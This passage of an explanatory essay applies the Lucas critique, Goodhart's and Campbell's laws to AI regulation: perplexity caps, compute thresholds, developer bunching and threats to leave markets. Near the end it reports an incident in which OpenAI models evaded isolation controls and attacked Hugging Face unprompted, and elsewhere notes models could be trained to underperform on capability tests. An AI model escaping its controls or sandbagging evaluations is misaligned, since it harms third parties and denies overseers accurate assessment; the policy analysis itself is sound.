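When a supply shock adds a point to inflation, the bank holds output down by half a point. Demand shocks, which have nothing to do with supply shocks, also move output, and the bank tries to offset them. If supply shocks have a variance of 1, a line fitted to inflation and output has the slope

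0.5 − 0.5/(D + 0.25)

where D is the variance of the demand shocks that the bank fails to offset. If D is 4, the slope is 0.38. If the bank learns to halve the effect of every demand shock, D falls to 1 and the slope falls to 0.10. The data now contain fewer booms that raise inflation and relatively more supply shocks, where high inflation comes with low output.

Firms set prices the same way throughout, and the true effect is always 0.5. A forecaster who relied on the estimated 0.10 would underestimate the inflation from a deliberate boom by a factor of five.

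### Modest interventions

Central banks have to make forecasts while this dispute continues. In *Modest policy interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) looked for policy changes whose effects a model fitted to past data can forecast. They split a policy's effect into the *direct effect*, which occurs if people still believe the old rule is in force, and the *expectations-formation effect*, which comes from people revising that belief. A *modest intervention* is a change small enough, relative to past variation, that people have no reason to revise their belief about the rule.

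To judge whether a planned policy is likely to shift estimated relations, Leeper and Zha divide the policy's direct effect by the standard deviation that such effects normally have over the same number of months or quarters. A ratio near 2 or higher is a warning that the relations may shift, because ordinary variation seldom produces an effect that large.

Suppose a central bank's interest rate departs from its usual rule by an independent random amount each quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points, and each point below the rule permanently raises prices by 1 percent. The random effects partly cancel, so their total over n quarters has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √n percent. The bank now plans to keep its rate 0.2 points below the rule.

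- After 4 quarters, the direct effect on prices is 0.8 percent and the usual standard deviation is 0.5 percent. The ratio is 1.6.
- After 16 quarters, the direct effect is 3.2 percent and the usual standard deviation is 1 percent. The ratio is 3.2.

No single step is unusual, since 0.2 is less than 0.25, but sixteen in the same direction look like a new rule because ordinary departures go in both directions. If the bank instead made one cut of 0.8 points and then went back to its rule, the ratio after 16 quarters would be only 0.8.

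Leeper and Zha simulated an economy that switches between two rules, one with money growth of about 3 percent a year and one with about 13 percent. People see how fast money grows and have to infer which rule is in force. In one experiment, money growth was two-thirds of a standard deviation too high in each of 48 months. People began 98 percent sure that the low-growth rule was in force and ended 4 percent sure. This change in beliefs, called the expectations-formation effect, lowered output by nearly 4 percent after four years, canceling the direct gain. In another experiment, the same total stimulus came in the first four months. People soon thought the rule had changed, but they returned to their earlier view when the stimulus stopped. After four years, the expectations-formation effect on output was only about a twentieth as large as in the first experiment.

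The ratio can be high even when the expectations-formation effect is small. When the two rules were closer together, with money growth of 6.4 and 9.4 percent a year, the sustained stimulus had a ratio above 3 for output but almost no expectations-formation effect. A low ratio can also be misleading if people weren't confident about the old rule.

### When to expect a large shift

Large policy changes are riskier to forecast than small ones, and Rudebusch himself warns against applying a historically stable model to policy rules outside past experience. People also have more reason to adjust to a lasting change than to a brief one, as the money growth experiments show.

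Announcing a policy can speed up the adjustment, because people no longer have to infer the new rule from a series of surprises. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, note that forecasts based on policy surprises are sensible only for modest policies over short periods. The better path they calculated for American interest rates from 2006 required large surprises for several quarters in a row, and they doubted that the public would keep being surprised. For announced policies, they follow McKay and Wolf, who use measured responses to news about future policy.

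The last condition is that the people affected have much at stake. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud argued that people take account of a policy change only when it affects them directly. In Rudebusch's simulations, roughly doubling the economy's sensitivity to interest rates raised the highest detection rate from 15.8 to 45 percent.

Many estimates of small shifts in these relations come from central banks adjusting interest rates they had set for decades, and most households have little reason to study the rule the banks follow. A first law on large training runs, or a first ban on selling advanced chips to a country, is a large and public change aimed at a few companies with billions of dollars at stake. A forecaster can't use Leeper and Zha's ratio to show that such a policy is modest, because the ratio divides by past variation in the policy and there isn't any.

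## Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Governments sometimes try to achieve a goal by controlling a statistic that has moved with it in the past. In the 1970s Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, and Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, separately described how such plans go wrong. Their observations, now called Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, resemble the Lucas critique, and people often treat all three as the same idea.

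### British money after 1971

Around 1970, economists at the Bank of England found that the amount of money people held had followed incomes and interest rates fairly closely. If higher interest rates made bonds more attractive than bank deposits, the Bank could slow the growth of money by raising rates. In 1971 the authorities dropped their ceilings on bank lending and relied mainly on interest rates instead. Broad money, which includes most bank deposits as well as cash, grew by more than 20 percent a year in 1972 and 1973, much faster than the economists' equations implied.

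The 1971 reform had also encouraged banks to compete for deposits. Suppose people cut their deposits by 2 percent for each percentage point that the gap between bond and deposit rates widens. If bond rates rise by 3 points and deposit rates don't change, deposits fall by 6 percent. If banks raise their deposit rates by 2.5 points to keep their customers, the gap widens by only half a point and deposits fall by 1 percent. The old data came from years when banks seldom competed this way, so an equation fitted to them would still predict a 6 percent fall.

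In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The events of 1971 to 1973 are imperfect evidence for this, because the authorities deregulated the banks just as they began to rely on the equations, and the new competition might have broken the relation anyway. Better evidence comes from the period after December 1973, when the Bank began to penalize banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by helping customers borrow from lenders outside the banking system, so credit kept growing outside the measured money supply. After the government ended the penalties in 1980, much of this lending returned to the banks and the measured money supply jumped.

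The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 article about audits of British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is about whether a number still measures what it should, while Goodhart was concerned with whether the link between interest rates and money still holds when a government relies on it.

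### Campbell on crime figures

Campbell's law, which he published in 1979, is that the more heavily people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator and the more likely it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor."

One of his examples is the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that the police count as solved. Suppose the police have solved 20 of 100 burglaries, and a burglar they have just caught confesses to 15 of the others in return for a lighter sentence. The clearance rate rises from 20 to 35 percent without any more detective work, which makes it misleading, especially if some of the confessions are false. The practice is also unjust, because the burglar who admits to the most crimes may get the lightest sentence.

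Campbell thought that test scores could be good indicators of achievement when teachers aimed at general competence. He described a program in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much their pupils' scores improved. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

### Telling the three ideas apart

A school district and its reading test can illustrate each idea without the other two.

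Suppose that parents usually hire a tutor when their child does badly on a reading test, and the district announces free tutoring from next year. Some parents stop paying for tutors at once, and the old link between scores and private tutoring breaks. This is Lucas's problem, because people choose differently when they expect different conditions. The test still measures reading accurately, and the district wasn't using the link to control anything.

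Goodhart's problem could arise if a school district noticed that children with more books at home read better, and sent every family a hundred books. The number of books at home would then be a worse predictor of how well children read, because in the old data it reflected how much parents cared about reading, which a delivery of books doesn't change. The regularity fails when the district uses it for control, even though parents behave as before and nobody cheats. Similarly, the Phillips curve flattens under a skillful central bank even though firms go on setting prices in the same way.

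Suppose instead that the district has paid principals according to test scores for twenty years. Every school drills its pupils on old test questions and neglects science, and every score is about 10 points too high. This is Campbell's problem, because the incentive has corrupted both the scores and the teaching. But nobody is adjusting to a new policy. The scores may still predict which pupils will graduate, because adding 10 points to every score leaves the differences between pupils unchanged. A forecaster could keep using the scores until the district changed how it paid principals.

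### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also change behavior without any new policy, if people act on it. In the 1920s the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made accurate economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the subject, recounts that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a forecaster can in principle find a forecast that equals the outcome it causes.

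Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this idea into machine learning. They write D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes that results when a model with parameters θ makes the forecasts. The forecast is *performatively stable* if no other forecast would fit those outcomes better:

θ\* = the θ that minimizes the average loss on outcomes drawn from D(θ\*)

The loss is a penalty for errors, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

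One of their examples is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that 10 percent of a group would default if the bank forecast no risk at all, and each point of forecast risk adds half a point to the default rate. The stable forecast is 20 percent, because

10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20

A bank that starts with a forecast of 10 percent will see 15 percent of borrowers default. If it then forecasts 15 percent, it will see 17.5 percent default. Each correction halves the remaining distance to 20 percent. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable forecast if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecast and the loss function is well behaved.

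Without such conditions, there may be no stable forecast. For example, if every driver avoids a road when the forecast chance of a jam is at least one half and takes it otherwise, the road will be empty after a forecast of 1 and jammed after a forecast of 0. A forecaster who keeps changing the forecast to match the last outcome will alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

A stable forecast can also be a bad one to use. In the loan example, the average squared error at the stable forecast is 0.16. If the bank forecast no risk, only 10 percent would default and the average squared error would be 0.10. This false forecast would do better on the bank's own measure of accuracy because it leads to fewer defaults. But a bank that forecasts 20 percent and sees 20 percent has no reason to suspect this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable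 forecast produces can't refute it.

The theory assumes that D stays fixed, so the same model always leads to the same outcomes. If a new law let borrowers refinance cheaply, their response to a high interest rate would change, and so would D. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, warns against the similar mistake of thinking that modeling how a system changes over time answers Lucas, since the models he criticized already did that.

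### The proposal to limit perplexity

Developers train large language models in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the training strengthens whatever earns a high score. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text after the pretraining stage:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

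where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If the model always gives the right piece a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. Lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the pretraining loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed using perplexity to compare developers and to inform shared safety standards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross common limits, based on "perplexity and other measurements," until they can better understand and monitor their models.

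On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI more capable than people) may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan, under which a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the shared measure, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ." They argued that cautious developers fall behind without common rules, and said that OpenAI's own pause in September had hurt its competitive position.

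Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has remained useful as a measure of AI ability while many other tests have become obsolete. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on training compute would miss if developers learned to get more from the same compute.

### Perplexity before any limit

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If developers set a limit 0.05 below OpenAI's latest loss, OpenAI would reach it in more than two years at the earlier pace, but in less than four months at the recent one.

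The recent pace may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining and then applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the drop comes from catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

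The scores also miss much of the progress before 2026. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. Most of OpenAI's progress between them came from training after pretraining.

All these figures come from years when developers were trying to lower perplexity, or at least had no reason to keep it high. Under a limit, a developer would want its score to understate its model's ability.

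### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes these drawbacks and gives his figures.

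Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss could have stopped the less capable model first. These gaps aren't an example of Goodhart's law, because loss was already an incomplete measure of capability before anyone proposed limiting it.

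Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. As an extreme example, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives a probability of zero to text that does occur. A developer could also raise perplexity more subtly. For example, if a model gives every correct piece of text a probability of one half, and its developer then trains it to give one in a hundred of those pieces a probability of one in a million, its perplexity rises from 2 to about 2.28, although it loses very little ability.

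Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably catch blatant tricks by reading the training code and data and briefly retraining a model to reveal hidden abilities. Other cases would be harder to judge. For example, a developer might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several pieces of text at once, and the change might also raise its measured perplexity.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The shift would be an example of Lucas's problem, since developers would change their training methods in response to the limit. If those methods were also more dangerous, the limit would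 reduce the safety it was meant to protect, much as Campbell warned.

### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how quickly AI improves when perplexity stays the same. He used 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a line that predicts each model's capability score from its loss and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. Ivanov concludes that if the result carries over to the leading developers, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

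The 6.9 points a year is a reduced-form relation, observed while developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would probably move researchers and chips to reinforcement learning, and scores at a fixed perplexity could rise faster than that. But reinforcement learning may eventually need better pretrained models, and progress would then slow. Ivanov himself doubts that the trend would hold under a cap. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the cap.

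They also expect developers to keep discovering better pretraining methods that they can't yet use. If the limit loosened, developers could quickly catch up to where they would have been without it, and so could a single developer that broke it. Altman and Brockman intend the limits to loosen over time, which gives developers a reason to keep such discoveries ready.

Larsen and colleagues still support a cap, provided a reasonable third party administers it. They argue that even a temporary delay could be worthwhile, that developers could amend the standard as they found ways around it, and that an incomplete cap can be a basis for a better one. Their case doesn't depend on perplexity remaining as good a measure as it was before the cap.

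Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than the dispute suggests. Pachocki's proposal already included "other measurements," and Larsen and colleagues note that he acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan wants to add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would make it harder for a developer to escape the limit by switching to reinforcement learning. But a developer could also train a model to do badly on a capability test, so the additional measures would need auditing too.

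Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Without those details, neither developers nor anyone forecasting a limit's effects can judge how much it would be worth spending to get around it.

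## How developers respond to training-compute thresholds

Several governments already use training compute to decide which AI models and developers have legal duties. The amount above which these duties apply is called a *compute threshold*. If many developers shrank their training runs to stay below a threshold, an unusual number of models would fall just under it, a pattern economists call *bunching*.

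### The thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025 and apply regardless of the developer's revenue. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

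California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more compute than that. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold.

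SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers above the compute threshold that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally (HSF Kramer, *California passes broad safety and transparency law for frontier AI developers*, 2025). The law also requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. No developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue, may retaliate against employees who report violations.

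New York and Illinois have since passed laws inspired by California's SB 53 (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). Like California's, these laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). New York's law also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a revenue test of $500 million, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A draft federal bill would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

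Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the Californian one.

### The developer's choice

Suppose a developer has enough chips for a run of size C, which is above the threshold T. It will go ahead with the full run if

value of a run of size C − value of a run of size T > cost of compliance

As an illustration, let each tenfold increase in compute be worth $200 million to the developer, after it has paid for the chips and electricity, and let compliance cost $20 million. Cutting the run from C to T then loses

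$200 million × log₁₀(C/T)

A developer planning a run at 1.2 times the threshold would lose about $16 million by cutting it to the threshold. This is less than the $20 million cost of compliance, so the developer cuts the run. At 1.5 times the threshold, cutting would lose about $35 million, so the developer keeps the planned size and complies. The loss equals the compliance cost when the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of planned compute to the threshold is 20/200, or 0.1, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.26. Developers therefore cut only runs planned at less than about 1.26 times the threshold. If they plan 30 models in each tenfold range of compute, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 3 of them fall in that band.

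The number of models that developers would shrink is proportional to the cost of compliance divided by the value of a tenfold increase in compute. Doubling the cost to $40 million would raise the number to 6. If a tenfold increase were worth $2 billion, as it might be to one of the largest developers, the band would end at 1.02 times the threshold and would probably contain no models. Smaller developers have more reason to stay below the threshold, but SB 53's revenue test exempts them from the heavier duties.

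The calculation includes the full $20 million for every model, but some of that is the one-time cost of writing a safety framework and hiring people to run it. If those one-time costs are $18 million, a developer that already has one model above the threshold pays $2 million for the next, and would shrink it only if its training compute were within about 2 percent of the threshold. Bunching should therefore come mainly from developers approaching the threshold for the first time.

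How much developers bunch below a threshold also depends on where they expect it to be next year. The California Department of Technology must advise the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions. A developer that expects California to adopt 10^25 soon gains little by stopping at 9 × 10^25 today, because that would only postpone most of the cost of complying. Similarly, firms in Lucas's tax credit example respond to the pattern of rates they expect, not just to this year's rate. A threshold that developers expect to be permanent should produce more bunching than one under annual review.

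### Looking for bunching

Economists have studied bunching mostly in tax records, at incomes where a person's tax rate or tax bill jumps. They count the taxpayers in narrow income bands, fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the jump, and use the curve to estimate how many people would be in the nearby bands without the jump. Suppose they estimate 1,000 taxpayers in each of the bands just below and just above the jump, but count 1,400 below and 600 above. A count of 1,000 typically varies by about 32 by chance, so they can be confident that people are keeping their reported incomes below the jump.

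The counts for AI models are tiny. In the example above, the smooth curve would predict 3 models in the band just below the threshold and 3 in the band just above. If all 3 developers above the threshold shrink their runs to fall in the lower band, the counts become 6 and 0. Chance alone would put all 6 models in the lower band 1.6 percent of the time, so a researcher with perfect data could barely detect a complete response. If only 2 of the 3 developers responded, the counts would be 5 and 1, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 11 percent of the time.

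Many developers keep their training compute secret, so Epoch AI often has to infer it from a model's scores on standard tests. When it checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, much more than the factor of 1.26 between the bottom and top of the band.

Whether a model is counted as below the European threshold can depend on a judgment call. The developer of Inflection-2.5 said that it used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and below the threshold. Epoch AI instead recorded it as 1.0 × 10^25, the figure the developer had reported for Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 outperforms that model. Inflection-2 came out in 2023, before the AI Act became law, so the Act's duties don't explain its round number. Developers who like round numbers could produce some bunching without any law, so a researcher would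 have to compare the pattern before and after the duties began.

Epoch AI's list is useful for the "before" half of that comparison because it ends around the middle of 2025, just before the European duties began. It includes six models with training-compute estimates from 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If developers now avoid training just above the threshold, later lists should show fewer models in that range. But three of the six came from Saudi and Chinese developers, which may not plan to sell them in Europe. That leaves three models, two of them from the same company.

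### Forecasts of how many models a law will cover

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which gave the projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, works from the total supply of compute down to individual models:

1. The compute used for AI grows by a median of 4.1 times a year. This is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. Developers spend 40 percent of it on training the models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users.
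3. The largest run of the year takes between 5 and 50 percent of the training compute. Developers divide the total among models of different sizes as they did from 2017 to 2023.

In those years, each tenfold range of model size received roughly ten times as much total compute as the range below it, so each range contained about the same number of models. The even spread in the example above is therefore realistic. The forecast's 90 percent range is 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81 and the range is 45 to 148.

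Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead. It assumes that this run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, that the number of notable new models grows by 18 percent a year, and that other models are spread out below the largest much as they were from 2010 to 2024. On these assumptions, the median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment levels off and rises to 528 if it booms. If the median grows at a constant percentage rate between the two dates, it reaches about 118 at the end of 2028, which is within the other forecast's range.

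Neither forecast accounts for how developers would respond to the laws. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* acknowledges that the laws could make releasing models above a threshold less attractive, in which case its count would be too high.

The example gives a rough idea of how much too high the forecast could be. The medians imply about 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. If developers keep a tenth of these just below 10^25, the forecast count of 165 models above that threshold falls by about 8, or 5 percent. The forecast's range runs from 38 percent below the median to 85 percent above it. For a regulator deciding how many staff to hire, a wrong guess about the growth of compute would matter much more than bunching on this scale.

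The forecasts also assume that the laws will not change. One reason for forecasting the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations was an American export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have restricted models of that size. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

By around the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below that level but might be above it. That count of 33 fits the near-doubling that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected for 2025, but it came before the European duties began, so it can't show how developers respond to them.

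### Why most of 2026's Claude models stayed under 10^26

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Outside estimates had been higher. Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, at 1.5 × 10^26, though it called this speculative and thought anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 was plausible. Even starting from the bottom of that range, Anthropic's largest run would have reached 2.3 × 10^26 by spring 2026 if compute had grown 4.6 times a year. The comparison is loose because Anthropic releases models in several sizes, and "most" may refer largely to the smaller ones.

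SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, seems to give Anthropic little incentive to keep its models below the threshold, though a forecaster applying the Lucas critique might suspect that it does so. "Most" suggests that at least one model used more than 10^26 FLOP, which is enough to bring a developer under the law. Anthropic's revenue is also far above $500 million, so it would already have the heavier duties, and keeping its other models below the threshold would only spare it some extra reports. If it were avoiding the threshold anyway, its models should cluster just below 10^26 FLOP. To check this, a researcher would need to know whether they used, for example, 9 × 10^25 FLOP or 2 × 10^25.

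Better algorithms are a more promising explanation, though they can't be the whole one. Soon after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that efficiency gains could let developers train more capable and riskier models with less than 10^26 FLOP. But if the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds in a year, a developer can either train last year's model with a third of the compute or use the same compute to train a better one. Developers competing for the lead have usually wanted the better model.

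Developers may have found better uses for their chips. For example, they may have moved spending from pretraining to reinforcement learning. That shift could explain a good deal if McCandlish counted only pretraining compute. If he counted both, as SB 53 does, the shift would leave the total unchanged.

The law doesn't count the compute used to run models for users. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, so a developer that expects billions of requests has a reason to train a smaller model for longer, or to stop at a smaller training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* allowed for some of this by cutting the share of compute used to train released models from 40 to 30 percent. With total compute growing 4.1 times a year, training compute would still grow about 3.1 times in the year of the cut.

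The most likely explanation is better algorithms and the cost of running large models for many users, with the law playing little part. If so, the forecasts would be too high because the relation between leading developers and large training runs changed for reasons unrelated to policy. Lucas criticized forecasters for overlooking the effect of policy on behavior. A regulator who saw fewer models than expected above 10^26 operations and concluded that developers were avoiding the law would be making the opposite mistake.

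### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says this happened during internal tests of the models' hacking ability, with some safeguards turned down. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face without being told to. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it.

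Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Either of two provisions could explain this. The models may have used less than 10^26 FLOP, in which case the law wouldn't cover them however much harm they did. Or the harm may not have been a kind that must be reported. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and a catastrophe must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this greatly adds to the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI described compromised computer systems, not injuries, so the incident could have fallen outside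 the law even if the models used well over 10^26 FLOP.

If the models were too small, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would probably cover the next incident of this kind. If the harm was too slight, a lower threshold would change nothing, and the legislature would have to redefine what developers must report.

California's review, published in November 2026, recommends changes that would address both. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies among the proposals. A standard that applied to every developer would remove the reason to shrink a training run, but small developers would then have to pay to comply.

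Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that European law required developers to report an incident like this one, but may not require them to report future ones. European law has both a lower compute threshold than California's and a different definition of a serious incident, so comparing the two doesn't show which provision explains the difference in reporting requirements.

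### Whether 10^25 is too low

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to the 10^25 threshold in the federal draft. There is a reasonable case against it, since the forecasts above suggest it would cover about twice as many models by the end of 2028 as a 10^26 threshold. It would also cover a model like GPT-4, which is now far behind the leading systems. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a threshold puts unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models.

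There are fewer companies with duties than models above the threshold, though. Only 12 developers made the 33 models that Epoch AI found above 10^25 FLOP, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of those models. A revenue test like California's could exempt the smallest developers.

McCandlish's disclosure is evidence that 10^26 has become too high. A law that applied only to individual models above that threshold would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, including any that were among the most capable in the world. Revenue and compute can also be poor guides to how safe a model is. The Carnegie Endowment points out that California's threshold would not have covered the Chinese developer DeepSeek's latest models in 2025, although the American government found in tests that they were far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

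A threshold could instead move with the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But a developer starting a run can't be sure how large its rivals' runs will be, and the California Department of Technology has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition will apply to them. One company's enormous run could also release all its competitors from their duties, even if their models were as dangerous as before.

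A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would give the leading developers less reason to shrink their training runs than one of 10^26. With the same illustrative values as before, a developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would give up about $16 million to get below 10^26, but about $216 million to get below 10^25. Compliance costs $20 million in either case, so shrinking the run would save money only at the 10^26 threshold. At 10^25, the developers with a reason to shrink their runs would mostly be smaller companies training their first large model.

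## Threats to leave a market and what firms then did

A developer can also avoid a law by keeping its product out of places where the law applies. Companies often warn that a bill would force them to do this, and the bill's opponents repeat the warning as a forecast. Technology companies have rarely abandoned a whole market over a new rule, but several have delayed products or removed features, sometimes for years.

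### The participation condition

A firm stays in a market if its profit there under the rule exceeds the profit from its best alternative. Economists call this the *participation condition*. A large company also has to consider whether complying will encourage other governments to copy the rule, so it stays if

S − c × L > A

where S is the yearly profit from offering the full product under the rule, and A is the yearly profit from the best alternative. L is what the company would lose each year if other places copied the rule, and c is how much its compliance raises the chance that they will.

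Suppose a company earns $500 million a year in a market, and complying with a new rule would cost $100 million, so S is $400 million. It could instead earn $350 million by selling a version without the feature the rule covers. If no other jurisdiction will copy the rule, the company complies. But if copies elsewhere would cost it $2 billion a year, and complying makes them 5 percentage points more likely, the expected loss is $100 million. Complying is then worth only $300 million, so the company removes the feature. It stays in the market because leaving would earn it nothing. A forecaster who compared only complying and leaving would have wrongly predicted that customers in that market would get the full product.

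The risk that other governments will copy a law varies from law to law. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies' privacy policies still use terms from the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, even outside Europe. These policies showed little influence from the AI Act, and few other governments had copied it. Widespread copying can also give a company less reason to leave a market, since a company that already complies in several large markets pays little extra to comply in one more.

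*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public. If so, a developer that keeps a model out of Europe may still have to pay some compliance costs, which would lower A.

### What a threat shows before a law passes

On May 24, 2023, while the EU was still drafting the AI Act, OpenAI's Sam Altman said in London that the company would try to comply but could "cease operating" in the EU if it failed. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that he was worried the draft might class models like GPT-4 as "high risk," which would bring additional safety requirements. Two days after his London remarks, he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* quotes him as saying that week that he had heard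 the draft was "going to get pulled back."

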